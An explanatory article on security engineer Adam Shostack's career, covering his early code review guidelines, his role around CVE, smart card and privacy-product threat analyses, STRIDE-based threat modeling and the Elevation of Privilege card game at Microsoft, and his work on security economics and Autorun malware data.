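# Adam Shostack: his career and his work on threat modeling

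## Before Microsoft: code review, names for vulnerabilities and privacy software

Adam Shostack is an American security engineer, author and consultant. His main subject is threat modeling, looking for what could go wrong with a system while it is still a design and easy to change. He wrote a textbook on it, made a card game out of it, and now teaches it through his own firm. He was also involved in the early days of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each known software flaw one shared name.

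In 1996 Shostack was reviewing code for a bank. By January 1999 he was at Netect, a startup whose HackerShield program scanned networks for known flaws. Netect soon became part of BindView, a larger security company, which he left in September 1999 to become Director of Technology at Zero-Knowledge Systems, a Montreal privacy company. He was at Microsoft by August 2006, when a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, *Performing Code Reviews* (2006), referred to Microsoft's Mike Howard as "my co-worker". He stayed for nearly a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *About Adam Shostack*; that consultancy came after Microsoft. His books are *The New School of Information Security* (2008, with Andrew Stewart), *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014) and *Threats: What Every Engineer Should Learn from Star Wars* (2023).

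Three terms recur throughout his work: threat, vulnerability and threat modeling. A threat is something that could go wrong with a system because someone attacks or misuses it. Suppose an online shop emails a six-digit code to any customer who forgets a password. A stranger might reset a customer's password and order goods on the customer's card. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a product that an attacker can use. The shop's software has one if it accepts any number of wrong codes, because the stranger can have a program try all million possibilities. Threat modeling means examining the design, usually with a diagram, to find threats and decide what to do about them. A team that sketches the browser, the web server and the mail service, and asks what happens when somebody guesses codes, will probably limit the number of attempts before anyone writes the software. This prevents the vulnerability,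 though strangers will still want to get into other people's accounts.

### Code review at Fidelity

In the summer of 1996, Shostack asked other security people for guidelines on reviewing source code. He told the Cypherpunks mailing list in *Re: Code Review Guidelines* (1996) that he got "about 50 me-toos, but no guidelines". He therefore wrote his own and put a draft online that August. His employer, the financial company Fidelity, gave him permission to release the text, which he later acknowledged. The public version replaces the company's name with "Acme Widgets".

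Shostack's group ran the firewall between the company's network and the internet, and operated programs that other departments wrote. In *Source Code Review Guidelines* (1996), he told those departments what to bring to a review and what the reviewers would send back. He justified being stricter than the company was with its phone or mail business by explaining that a person handles each call and letter, while an attacker online can automate a small scam until it becomes a huge theft.

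Much of the advice still holds. A program that expects a computer's name should accept only the characters such names contain, rather than search the input for dangerous characters, because lists of those are rarely complete. Programmers should avoid certain standard functions in C, such as one that copies text without checking whether it fits, and Shostack named a safer replacement for many of them. Programs had to log what they did, but not passwords. Encryption had to use algorithms that outsiders had reviewed in public. When the reviewers could not agree on a verdict, they adopted the least favorable one that everybody could accept.

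Developers also had to supply a diagram showing the flow of data between the client, the server and the proxy between them, and a text explaining "what threats the code is expected to deal with", and how. A modern reader would call this a threat model, but Shostack (2022), looking back on the guidelines in *25 Years in Application Security*, wrote that there was "no concept that what we were doing was modeling threats", and no attempt to standardize how reviewers came to understand the code. Developers had to list threats, but nobody gave them a method for finding any, so the list depended on what each developer could think of.

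He also acknowledged that the group had almost no tools for analyzing code automatically and knew fuzzing (feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks) mostly as a theory. It spent a lot of effort explaining how to write privileged code safely, when it could have required programs to run without special privileges. In 1997 Shostack spent a few days trying to determine whether an attacker could exploit a program that releases the same piece of memory twice. He didn't find a way, but attackers later did. He gives no figures for the flaws that the reviews caught, so it is unclear how well the process worked.

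### A shared name for each vulnerability

Code review catches flaws before a program goes into use, while a scanner such as Netect's HackerShield checks running computers for known vulnerabilities. In the late 1990s every scanner maker kept its own database of these vulnerabilities and gave them its own names.

In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) described the resulting confusion from the customer's side. They worked at MITRE, a nonprofit company that gives technical support to the US government, and were trying to combine the output of several security tools. One flaw, discovered in 1991, let outsiders get into a file-sharing system called NFS by guessing an identifier. One database listed it as "nfs-guess", and a competing scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". The public advisory, which also covered other flaws, was titled "SunOS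 NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". A person had to read all three descriptions to tell that they concerned the same flaw. Counting the flaws was also hard, because one source had 20 entries on NFS, another 13 and a third 4.

Cross-referencing the databases directly becomes impractical as their number grows. Each pair needs its own table of equivalents, so *n* databases need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, or 45 for ten databases. If each database maps to one shared list instead, ten databases need only ten tables. Adding an eleventh would require ten more tables with direct cross-referencing, but only one more with a shared list.

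Mann and Christey wanted the shared list to be as plain as possible. Other researchers were trying to classify vulnerabilities and could not agree on a system. Mann and Christey argued that a list of names could come first, as it had in chemistry. Lavoisier and his colleagues drew up a simple list of 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev published the periodic table. A CVE entry therefore began as a number and a short description, such as CVE-1999-0003 for a flaw in a program called the ToolTalk database server. In *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999) credited the project's steady progress to this narrow scope, which left participants less to argue about. They acknowledged that, as a result, an entry on its own would not tell an administrator how to fix anything.

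The list was useful almost at once for comparing products. MITRE's draft held 663 vulnerabilities by late April 1999. The team mapped two security tools to it and found that one covered 30 percent of the entries and the other 41 percent. Such comparisons had previously been extremely slow to make.

The official account, CVE's *History*, names Mann and Christey as co-creators. They presented their paper at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999. A working group formed and became a 19-member editorial board, and the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries.

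Shostack was in the audience at Purdue. In *25 Years of CVE*, on Shostack + Friends Blog, he recalls sitting a row or two behind the pair and wondering who MITRE was. His startup was spending a lot of time and money on working out what its competitors' scanners looked for, so he drove to MITRE's office in Burlington, Massachusetts, and lobbied people there, including three staff members he names, to do something with the idea. This is his own account, but other sources confirm that he sat on the board. According to CVE's *Editorial Board Meeting Summaries*, the board first met on 9 May 1999 and Christey met Shostack at MITRE on 29 July. A paper that Baker and colleagues presented in early September lists him as a member for BindView. He had joined by then, perhaps as early as May, but the records give no exact date.

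When he moved to Zero-Knowledge that same month, a colleague took over the BindView seat and he stayed on "primarily as an observer", according to a notice to the board, CVE's *Administrivia* (1999). CVE now lists him as an emeritus member, a status it gives to past members whose contributions it considers particularly significant. His company biography includes the phrase "Helped create the CVE". That is fair if creating includes lobbying and early committee work, but Mann and Christey conceived and designed it.

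The program's US federal funding almost lapsed in April 2025 before an 11-month extension. IT Brew (2026) found that board members still worried about money and slow administration, and that AI was adding to a surge in reported vulnerabilities.

### Asking who controls what

CVE deals with flaws already found. In the same year, Shostack worked with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier on predicting attacks from a design alone. *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do* (Schneier and Shostack, 1999) uses the example of smart cards, which are plastic cards with a small computer inside and no screen or keypad.

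Schneier and Shostack started from a difference between smart cards and ordinary desktop computers. The owner of a desktop computer usually controls its processor, storage, keyboard and screen, so a single trust boundary, the place where privileges or control change, surrounds them all. A smart card system divides control among several parties. One party carries the card, another owns the terminal that reads it, and others may own the data on the card, issue it, manufacture it or write its software. Schneier and Shostack called each such division a split. To find threats, the analyst writes down who holds each role and asks how each party could cheat each of the others.

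Take a stored-value card, meant as a substitute for cash. The customer holds the card, the merchant owns the terminal, and a bank both issues the card and owns the data on it, including the balance. Leaving aside the makers of the chip and the software, there are three parties, and so six combinations of cheat and victim. Some are easy to fill in:

- The merchant can cheat the customer. On a $1 purchase the terminal can tell the card to deduct $10 and then display whatever balance the merchant likes. The customer has no other screen to check.
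- The customer can cheat the bank. Anyone who manages to alter the balance on the card has in effect minted money, and the customer can take the card home and experiment on it for as long as it takes.
- The bank can cheat the customer, by collecting a record of purchases that the customer believed to be as anonymous as cash.

If a card is stolen, the thief does not care what happens to the account afterwards, so a bank that relies on billing customers for any discrepancy cannot deter the thief.

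One can fight each attack separately, for instance by limiting the card's payments to $1 a minute or having the bank's computers check for odd patterns. Schneier and Shostack preferred to remove splits, since a party cannot usefully cheat itself. If the card has its own screen and buttons, the customer no longer depends on the merchant's display, which eliminates that group of attacks. They admitted that such a card costs substantially more. Where a split had to stay, they wanted more openness, such as a portable reader that let customers check their own balance.

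Shostack says in *Papers and Talks by Adam Shostack* that the paper won the best-paper award at the first USENIX workshop on smart cards. He was less enthusiastic about it later, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, where he described its stance as that of experts who had thought hard about a problem and wanted to share their results. Any engineer can ask who controls what, but the paper reads as an analysis by specialists, and most of its readers would have needed specialists to repeat it on another system.

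### Freedom, and the case for publishing threat models

At Zero-Knowledge Systems, Shostack helped design a system that others would attack. The company sold Freedom, a service that hid who was browsing, chatting or sending email. Customers chose a pseudonym, and the software encrypted their traffic and sent it through a chain of up to three servers. Only the last server was visible to the destination website. Different organizations ran the servers, so no single operator could easily connect a customer with a site.

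In November 1999, Shostack and Goldberg (1999) set out in *Freedom 1.0 Security Issues and Analysis* to disclose every weakness they knew of in the company's product, which was unusual for a firm trying to sell one. They had collected these weaknesses partly by asking the product's programmers what was broken or worried them. They promise "the highest quality privacy protection available to the consumer today" but spend most of the paper on ways around that protection. A passage on court orders contains a stray question to colleagues about whether the company had a policy on warrants.

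One weakness was that an observer watching both ends of the chain might match bursts of data going in with bursts coming out, and so learn who was visiting which sites without breaking any encryption. Dummy traffic would blur the pattern. The company had planned it but left it off because it was hard to build and would add load to the servers. Shostack and Goldberg thought that only national intelligence agencies could watch enough of the network to match traffic this way.

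Email was easier to attack. Freedom attached a "reply block" so that people could answer a pseudonym's messages. The block held the customer's real address under layers of encryption, and a different server could remove each layer. A court could order Zero-Knowledge to remove its layer, which would identify the next server, then serve an order there and continue until it had the address. Freedom created these blocks by default. The way servers confirmed each other's identity also had a flaw. The two authors said an attack on it was possible but declined to explain how to carry it out.

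Back, Goldberg and Shostack published a successor, *Freedom 2.1 Security Issues and Analysis*, in May 2001, and the flaw in server identification was still there. They had grown more pessimistic about timing attacks and now thought dummy traffic was probably necessary but certainly not sufficient to prevent them. The company had meanwhile cut the default chain from three servers to one to make browsing faster, though customers could still choose three. Publishing the analyses told customers what they were getting, but the hard problems remained unsolved. Freedom sold poorly, and that experience informed Shostack's later writing on the economics of privacy.

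He has nonetheless drawn a general lesson from it. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) call on makers of software and digital hardware to do routinely what Zero-Knowledge did. (Loren Kohnfelder co-authored STRIDE, the list of threat types that Shostack later worked with at Microsoft.) They argue first that keeping threat models private is wasteful, because many makers already have one, and customers who cannot see it must guess or reconstruct it at great expense. An engineer who builds a purchased component into a larger product needs to know, for example, whether that component checks its input. If each side assumes that the other does it, the input goes unchecked. A hospital choosing between two infusion pumps might notice from the diagrams, before any negotiation or confidentiality agreement, that one sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud while the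 other can store them on the premises.

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that makers would benefit from publication too. Critics of the COVID exposure notification system that Apple and Google built in 2020 often objected to designs they had imagined, and a public document on risks helped people debate the real system. In the United States, makers of medical devices already submit threat models to the regulator, so publishing them would take little extra work. Kohnfelder and Shostack also cite the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires many products to have a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation from late 2027. They call this tantamount to requiring publication, but that is an overstatement, because the Act requires makers to keep the technical documentation available to the authorities and to tell users much less.

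Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the objection that publishing a threat model would help attackers. They reply that a threat model describes how a maker has protected a product. If reading it would help an attacker, the product probably has a real vulnerability, which the maker should fix instead of hiding. Determined attackers can also work out what they need without a published model. Iran presumably kept the workings of its Natanz nuclear plant secret, but the Stuxnet malware still got in. Makers may remove trade secrets and internal details, but they should not list the threats without the defenses, because customers would again have to take the maker's word that the defenses exist.

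The reply is persuasive for a product whose makers can fix it before they publish, but weaker for one that ships with flaws they cannot fix in time. Kohnfelder and Shostack mention one such case, old products that must stay compatible with even older ones, and argue that customers deserve to know about the compromise. They also acknowledge that an overlooked threat becomes easier to spot once the model is public. They do not measure how often publication helps attackers more than customers, relying instead on examples and their own experience and leaving tests to later research. Freedom, the first precedent on their list, is an example of a middle course, since its makers disclosed that the identification between servers was weak but did not publish how to carry out the attack.

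## At Microsoft: a method, a tool and a card game for finding design flaws

Before Shostack worked for Microsoft, he publicly criticized it in a paper that he now lists with the note "Microsoft hired me anyway." In January 2002, Bill Gates had told the whole company that security was now its highest priority. Shostack and Schneier responded with *Results, Not Resolutions*, on Schneier on Security (2002), which complained of Microsoft's "long-standing apathy towards security" and listed changes that outsiders could check. They wanted email programs to stop running scripts and server programs to stop running with administrator's powers. They also wanted Microsoft to leave features that most people did not need out of the standard installation, rather than include them switched off, and to publish new protocols at least a year before building them into products. They thought buffer overflows,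 the coding error everybody complained about, were comparatively easy to fix, and design mistakes were harder.

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack called himself the owner of threat modeling, "including processes, tools and training", within the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security steps Microsoft requires in making its products. A colleague's blog post from the time, Microsoft's *Shostack on Threat Modeling*, confirms this. He also worked on clearer security warnings and analyzed data on how malware spreads. In August 2014, at least eight years after he joined, the program for a conference where he presented *Elevation of Privilege* (Shostack, 2014) still listed Microsoft as his employer.

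### STRIDE, and why it needed a method

Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder created STRIDE, the list of six kinds of threat that is the basis for most of this work, in a 1999 internal Microsoft paper called "The threats to our products", years before Shostack arrived. In slides from 2008, Shostack credited STRIDE to three people, of whom only Garg was an author. A footnote in his paper of that year corrects the same mistake in an earlier version.

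Each threat violates a property that a secure system should have. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, pairs the threats and properties as follows. The examples use the online shop from the previous section.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in as a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the price in an order on its way to the shop |
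| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop cannot show otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone copies the list of customers' addresses |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests takes the shop offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary customer gains the power to issue refunds |

A team can't tell where to look from six words on a whiteboard, and by 2008 Microsoft had plenty of advice on that. In his slides, Shostack counted more than one new threat modeling process a year since 1999. He also listed complaints that one process had eleven steps, that the jargon was heavy, and that it "only works with an expert in the room". Microsoft wanted all its engineers to do threat modeling, and there would never be enough experts to help them all.

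### Four steps

The method in Shostack's 2008 paper has four steps: draw a diagram, list the threats, decide what to do about each, and check the work.

The team first draws a data flow diagram. Rectangles stand for external entities, such as people and other companies' systems, which the team does not control. Circles are processes (running code), pairs of parallel lines are data stores such as files and databases, and arrows are the data flows between them. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. A typical diagram at Microsoft had 10 to 150 elements.

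Hernan and colleagues gave some rules for recognizing a bad diagram. For instance, data cannot appear from nowhere, or go somewhere and never come out. In their example, a company collects sales figures from its staff, and the first draft of the diagram shows a database that nobody reads. The database's readers matter as much for security as anyone else who touches the data, though a designer might consider them out of scope because the customer never mentioned them.

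In the second step, the team uses STRIDE per element, which checks each part of the diagram only against the threats that usually affect that kind of part. The pairings come from Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's analysis of CVE entries and Microsoft's own security reports.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
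| Data store | | ✓ | logs only | ✓ | ✓ | | 3, or 4 for a log |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |

Take the part of the shop that resets forgotten passwords, and reduce it to one customer, one server process, one log of reset attempts and two data flows, from the customer to the server and from the server to the log. The table gives 2 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 18 prompts:

- **Customer (2).** A stranger could pose as the customer by guessing the six-digit code. A real customer could reset the password and later deny it.
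- **Server (6).** A fake site could pose as the shop's. An intruder could alter the program. The server could change a password and keep no evidence of who asked. An error message could reveal which email addresses have accounts. A flood of requests could stop the server working, and a malformed one could let a stranger run commands on it.
- **Log (4).** An intruder could change entries, delete the ones that would settle a dispute, read any codes recorded there, or fill the disk so that logging stops.
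- **Data flows (3 each).** Someone could alter, read or block the data on its way to the server, and again on its way to the log.

Some of these threats deserve little time. If the server and the log share a computer, the flow between them is much less exposed than the one that crosses the internet. In *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, Microsoft engineer Larry Osterman got at least 18 threats from a tiny diagram and thought many or most of them were not meaningful. For example, if a program treats all callers the same, a caller with a false identity is no threat. Osterman regarded sorting the meaningful threats from the rest as the real work. In his slides, Shostack allows a shortcut of checking at least the elements that touch a trust boundary.

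The third step, mitigation, has an order of preference. The best option is to redesign the system to remove the threat, perhaps by dropping the emailed codes. The next is a standard defense, such as a limit on attempts. The third is a newly invented defense, which is riskier. As a last resort, the team can accept the risk from the threat if company policy allows. In the fourth step, validation, team members check that the diagram matches the finished code, that they have considered every element, and that each threat has a mitigation.

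The table concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack expected other organizations to extend or replace it. Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that a team may deal with every threat to every part of a system and still not know that the whole is secure, because many threats appear only when somebody joins systems together.

### What the tool did, and what had gone wrong before

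In November 2008 Microsoft released the SDL Threat Modeling Tool as a free download. It automated the clerical part of the method. *Getting Started With The SDL Threat Modeling Tool* (Shostack, 2009) explains how, using a story about an imaginary team. The tool checked the diagram for mistakes as the user drew it, then applied the per-element table and listed the resulting prompts, with questions to make them concrete. It also filed bugs in the team's tracking system and produced reports, including one that ranked the parts of the program to test with random input.

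People still had to decide whether a threat was real. In the story, a program manager called Paul selects the database, reads the questions about tampering and realizes that nobody has specified who may connect to it. A skeptical tester then takes over, and within five minutes of going through the diagram, the team finds that an important component is missing.

In his 2008 paper, Shostack openly criticized the earlier methods, including Microsoft's own. The version in the company's SDL book had nine steps, and some of them, such as "determine threat types", were almost certainly too hard for non-experts and likely to start arguments among experts. He guessed that most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft had had at most two hours of training in it in the last few years. Many teams drew their diagrams from the bottom up, feature by feature, partly because the SDL's wording called for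 a threat model of each new feature as well as one of the entire product.

The advice to "think like an attacker" also failed. It meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit this because people said it as though it came naturally. Shostack suggests asking security experts to think like a professional chef, so they can see how the advice feels to engineers.

He also objected to DREAD, a scheme that scores each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. It adds up these scores without defining their scales. Without a definition of how a 4 for damage differs from a 7, two teams can give the same flaw very different totals, and either total will look like the result of a calculation. By his account, Microsoft added DREAD because a threat modeling method "obviously" needed some way to manage risk.

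It did help to fit the work into things that developers already did. Teams recorded threats as bugs and mitigations as features, and started security discussions by asking to see each other's threat models. Experts were still involved, though. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), someone who had been through "a threat model assessment or two" there recalled very knowledgeable people spending an hour looking for ways into a design on a whiteboard. He thought this was the best part, and added that there were also a lot of forms to fill out.

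### Elevation of Privilege, the game

A reviewer of Shostack's textbook, in IEEE's *Threat Modeling*, took the jaded view that "most developers couldn't spot a security problem if they stepped in it" and recommended his card game as a charming way for groups to get better at spotting them.

The game, Elevation of Privilege, has the same name as the last STRIDE threat. According to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, Shostack created it after hearing the computer scientist Laurie Williams describe an earlier security game, Protection Poker. The original instructions include thanks to Williams. Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege the Game* credits Shostack with developing the game "with assistance from many patient Microsoft developers".

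The original deck has 74 playing cards in six suits, one for each STRIDE threat. Every card except the aces has a specific threat on it. Not every suit is complete. In the textbook's appendix *Elevation of Privilege: The Cards* (2014), Shostack explains that there is no 2 of Tampering because he and his colleagues could not find another tampering threat common enough for a card.

Microsoft's *Elevation of Privilege Instructions* (2009) sets out rules similar to those of whist or hearts. The group draws a diagram of its system, and three to six players are dealt the whole deck. Whoever holds the 3 of Tampering leads. The others must play the same suit if they can, and the highest card in that suit takes the trick unless somebody plays an Elevation of Privilege card, which is trump. Each player reads their card aloud and tries to explain how the threat applies to the diagram. A player earns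 one point for explaining this successfully and another for taking the trick.

Suppose three of the shop's developers are playing, and the first leads the 3 of Spoofing, which describes an attacker who can try one credential after another with nothing to slow them down. She points out that the password reset page doesn't limit guesses. Somebody writes this down, and she gets a point. The second plays the king, which is about a default administrator password. The shop's system doesn't have one, so he gets no point. The third has no Spoofing cards and plays the 5 of Elevation of Privilege, which is about data that can take different routes through a program's checks. She remembers that the mobile app skips a check that the website makes. She gets one point for the threat and another for winning the trick, because Elevation of Privilege is the trump suit and her 5 beats the king.

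If players disagree about whether a threat is real, they ask whether the team would file a bug, request a feature or change the design because of it. A player who plays an ace must come up with a threat that isn't on any other card. Shostack advises groups to be lenient about this with beginners and strict with security experts.

Shostack calls the approach enticement. *Elevation of Privilege* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2012) describes people's eyes lighting up at conferences at the idea of a game. *Fast, Cheap, Good* (Shostack, 2023) explains what the design offers besides fun. The hints on the cards supply security knowledge that the players lack, and taking turns means that a quiet developer has to contribute. As they talk around the table, people can also ask what a card means without much embarrassment. If developers can find the ordinary threats this way, experts have more time for the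 unusual ones.

His evidence that the game works is mostly anecdotal, ranging from six-year-olds playing it to companies holding weekly sessions. The software company LogMeIn reported finding two or three new high-impact issues per session, according to tl;dr sec's *Game On! Adding Privacy to Threat Modeling*, a summary of a talk Shostack gave with LogMeIn's Mark Vinkovits. This is encouraging for about an hour's work, but nobody at LogMeIn seems to have checked what the same people would have found in an hour with a whiteboard and no cards. The format is clearly popular, as other groups have made versions for privacy, cloud services and machine learning.

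Shostack also worked on Control-Alt-Hack, a University of Washington card game about ethical hackers. Its makers put fun ahead of teaching, according to the *Control-Alt-Hack Technical Report*.

### A test with 57 students

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen of KU Leuven in Belgium measured how well beginners do with STRIDE per element. They observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a course. The students worked in teams, mostly of four, on a realistic system for publishing newspapers online. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each, well above Shostack's estimate for Microsoft's own staff. They had the SDL book's catalog of threats, arranged as trees, but did not use Microsoft's tool.

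The researchers counted a threat as correct if it matched an entry in the catalog, applied to the system and came with a realistic description. They counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalog and applied to the system, but the team gave no example of it. In the third year, the system already had controls on who could log in and what each user could do, and the teams drew much larger diagrams.

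| | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Students (teams) | 41 (10) | 16 (4) |
| Correct threats per hour of one person's work, without the write-up | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that the team missed | 64% | 69% |

Counting the time spent on the write-up lowered the rate for the first two years to 0.9 an hour. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students missed more denial of service threats than any other kind, and in the repudiation category they were wrong about as often as they were right. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most did not know how much they had overlooked.

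These results count against Shostack's claim in the 2008 paper that engineers with a little security knowledge could use the method and have "reasonable confidence that they have found important threats". The students had plenty of confidence but missed two thirds of the threats. However, Scandariato and colleagues gave every threat the same weight, so the missed threats may include many that a working team would have dismissed. They also did not compare STRIDE with another method or with none. The study doesn't show that the method slows down on a more developed system, because there were only four student teams in the third year and the difference in speed was not statistically significant.

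One of their side observations is more favorable. Before the third-year teams used STRIDE, their login requirements assumed that some mechanism existed. Afterwards they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. This is only four teams, but it suggests that the exercise taught them something even though their lists were incomplete.

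### Useful, fast and cheap

An anonymous reviewer of the 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones. Shostack replied in the published version, "I make no such claim." He claimed only that they were useful for the problems Microsoft had identified, and doubted that any approach could be right or wrong in general. Usefulness is a fair standard, but he published no figures to show that the approaches met it, and he listed how to measure threat models among the open problems for researchers.

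He made a fuller defense in *Fast, Cheap, Good*, which a magazine published as "Nothing Is Good Enough". The "nothing" is literal. Many organizations do no security work at all, so the alternative to a light method is often no method, and finding even a third of the threats may be a large improvement. People who build software will put only limited effort into security, and they will skip a method that requires too much.

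Shostack then distinguishes flaws that take deep security expertise to find, such as a subtle mistake in cryptography, from those that mainly take knowledge of the system. For example, once developers learn that a function for opening files often accepts a network address too, they can easily check every place where their program opens a file. If most flaws are of this second kind, developers with a few good hints will find many of them, and weeks of expert analysis are not worth the time. He admits that flaws might instead be spread evenly, and he has not measured which is true, though his whole case depends on it. He would judge a method by the time and effort it takes, the expertise it requires and the quality of its output. His own game is no longer especially quick, since others have devised methods that take less than an hour.

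He also considers the worry that bad security will drive out good, and answers that cheap clothes have not stopped people buying designer ones. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because shoppers can recognize cheap clothes, while the students in Leuven could not see that their threat models had missed about two-thirds of the threats.

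## The New School of Information Security and the case for better evidence

In *The New School of Information Security*, Shostack and Stewart (2008) complain that hardly anyone in security has figures to show that their methods work. Shostack's paper on threat modeling at Microsoft, published the same year, also lacked such figures. Shostack and Stewart argue that companies buy protection without knowing what works, and that they could find out.

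*The New School of Information Security* begins with security products that had disappointed people. Antivirus programs reliably caught only the viruses their makers had already catalogued, and programs that tried to recognize a virus by its behavior could be wrong half the time or more. Some companies had adopted technology to help customers tell genuine websites from fakes, but a 2007 study found one of the leading products ineffective 92 percent of the time. Crime seemed to grow along with spending on security.

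Buyers who can't tell whether a security product works rely on trends, established brands or vendor studies instead. Companies also keep their break-ins secret, so others can't learn from them, and a defense that works leaves little visible evidence.

Shostack and Stewart valued breach notices as a source of evidence. California and some other states had begun to require companies to tell people when their personal data might have been exposed. By 2008, more than half of all Americans had been sent such a notice. The public learned that a thief had taken a laptop with records on 26.5 million veterans, and that intruders had spent about 18 months inside the computers of the retailer TJX. With enough cases like these, a company can compare how often stolen laptops and network intrusions expose data, and spend accordingly. On their page for the book, Shostack and Stewart call the notices "the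 best thing to ever happen to information security".

However, breach notices cover only breaches that somebody detected, and mostly those in places with disclosure laws. *The New School of Information Security* includes the heading "Breach Data Is Not Actuarial Data". An insurer setting a premium would also need to know how many similar companies had no breach.

Shostack and Stewart use economics to ask who bears the loss when something goes wrong. In the United States, a criminal could get a credit card using someone else's date of birth and social security number. Lenders relied on the number because it was a cheap way to identify people, but the person whose number it was had to deal with the debt collectors. Each party behaved rationally and the result was still bad, so better technology alone would not fix it. Shostack and Stewart also draw on psychology. Drivers with antilock brakes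 may take more risks, and people with security software might do the same.

Shostack and Stewart end the book by asking the security profession to gather good data, analyze it, and look for ideas outside the field. They wanted the profession to test its beliefs in ways that could prove those beliefs wrong.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Rothke (2008), in *Book Review*, gave it nine out of ten but wanted more on how to fix things. He also thought its standards for statistics were too strict. The security center CERT had found that insiders were behind most incidents, and Rothke considered its figures good enough, especially alongside recent court cases. But a few court cases about spectacular frauds by employees don't show how common such frauds are. Austin (2008), in a review also titled *The New School of Information Security*, agreed with the book's direction but wasn't sure that it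 amounted to a new school. A libertarian reviewer, in Technology Liberation Front's *Amateurs Study Cryptography; Professionals Study Economics* (2008), disliked laws that force companies to disclose breaches but welcomed the data.

Shostack and Stewart acknowledged that not all of the book's ideas were new. In a comment reprinted in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *More New School Reviews* (2008), the security writer Gary McGraw placed the book in a school of security economics that Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier had helped lead.

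### Paying for privacy, and when to patch

Shostack had been working on these questions since at least 2002. After Freedom failed to sell in large numbers, people often asked him whether anyone would ever pay for privacy. According to his list of papers and talks, he answered that people always had and would continue to. He therefore looked for other obstacles. He wrote *Economic Barriers to the Deployment of Existing Privacy Technologies* (2002) with Joan Feigenbaum and two others for the first Workshop on Economics and Information Security. At the second workshop, he argued that government identity cards subsidize the invasion of privacy. A business can identify its customers with a card the state has already paid for, while customers who want to stay anonymous must pay for their own protection.

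*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), by Steve Beattie, Shostack and four others, deals with a more practical choice. A patch is a change to a program that fixes a flaw. Installing it at once risks breaking the system if the patch is itself faulty. Waiting lets other people discover the faults, but gives attackers more time to use the original flaw. The expected cost of installing on a given day is therefore:

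(chance of a faulty patch × its cost) + (chance of a break-in before that day × its cost)

Suppose a faulty patch would cost the online shop $10,000 and a break-in $50,000. With invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

| Install on | Faulty patch | Earlier break-in | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10% × $10,000 | 0% × $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Day 10 | 2% × $10,000 | 1% × $50,000 | $700 |
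| Day 30 | 1% × $10,000 | 4% × $50,000 | $2,100 |

Of these three days, day 10 is the best for installing the patch. But if attackers work faster and the chance of a break-in by day 10 is 5 percent, waiting until then costs $2,700, and the shop should install the patch at once. The arithmetic is easy, but the shop needs to know how often patches are faulty and how soon attacks begin.

### Autorun

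At Microsoft, Shostack had access to data on a scale that few researchers could match. Windows's Autorun feature started a program automatically when somebody inserted a CD or connected a USB drive. Malware on an infected computer could write a small file to the drive, and the next computer it was connected to would run the malware. Some malware instead added a false "Open folder to view files" option to the menu that appeared, and installed itself when the user chose it.

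Microsoft knew about the problem before Shostack's analysis. Its *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) announced that Windows 7 would restrict Autorun because abuse had risen since the start of the year. That November, Microsoft offered the same change for older versions, but users had to find and download it themselves. On 8 February 2011, it began distributing the change through Windows Update. The change still let CDs and DVDs start programs.

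In *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, Shostack (2011) explained that he had been classifying how attackers compromise Windows computers, and that malware using Autorun stood out. Holly Stewart (2011), a colleague in Microsoft's malware center, thanked him and others in her own post and called their joint analysis "pivotal in the decision to make this change". The fix already existed, so the claim in his Belfer Center biography that he "drove the Autorun fix into Windows Update" seems about right.

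The *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, 2011) described the analysis. Microsoft's free removal tool ran on more than 600 million computers a month. It recorded which malware it found, but not how the malware had arrived. The researchers therefore looked up the ways each of 27 common malware families could spread, and divided each family's infections equally among those ways. The Conficker worm could spread in four ways, so 100 Conficker infections counted as 25 for a software vulnerability, 25 for guessed passwords, 25 for Autorun on USB drives and 25 for Autorun on network drives.

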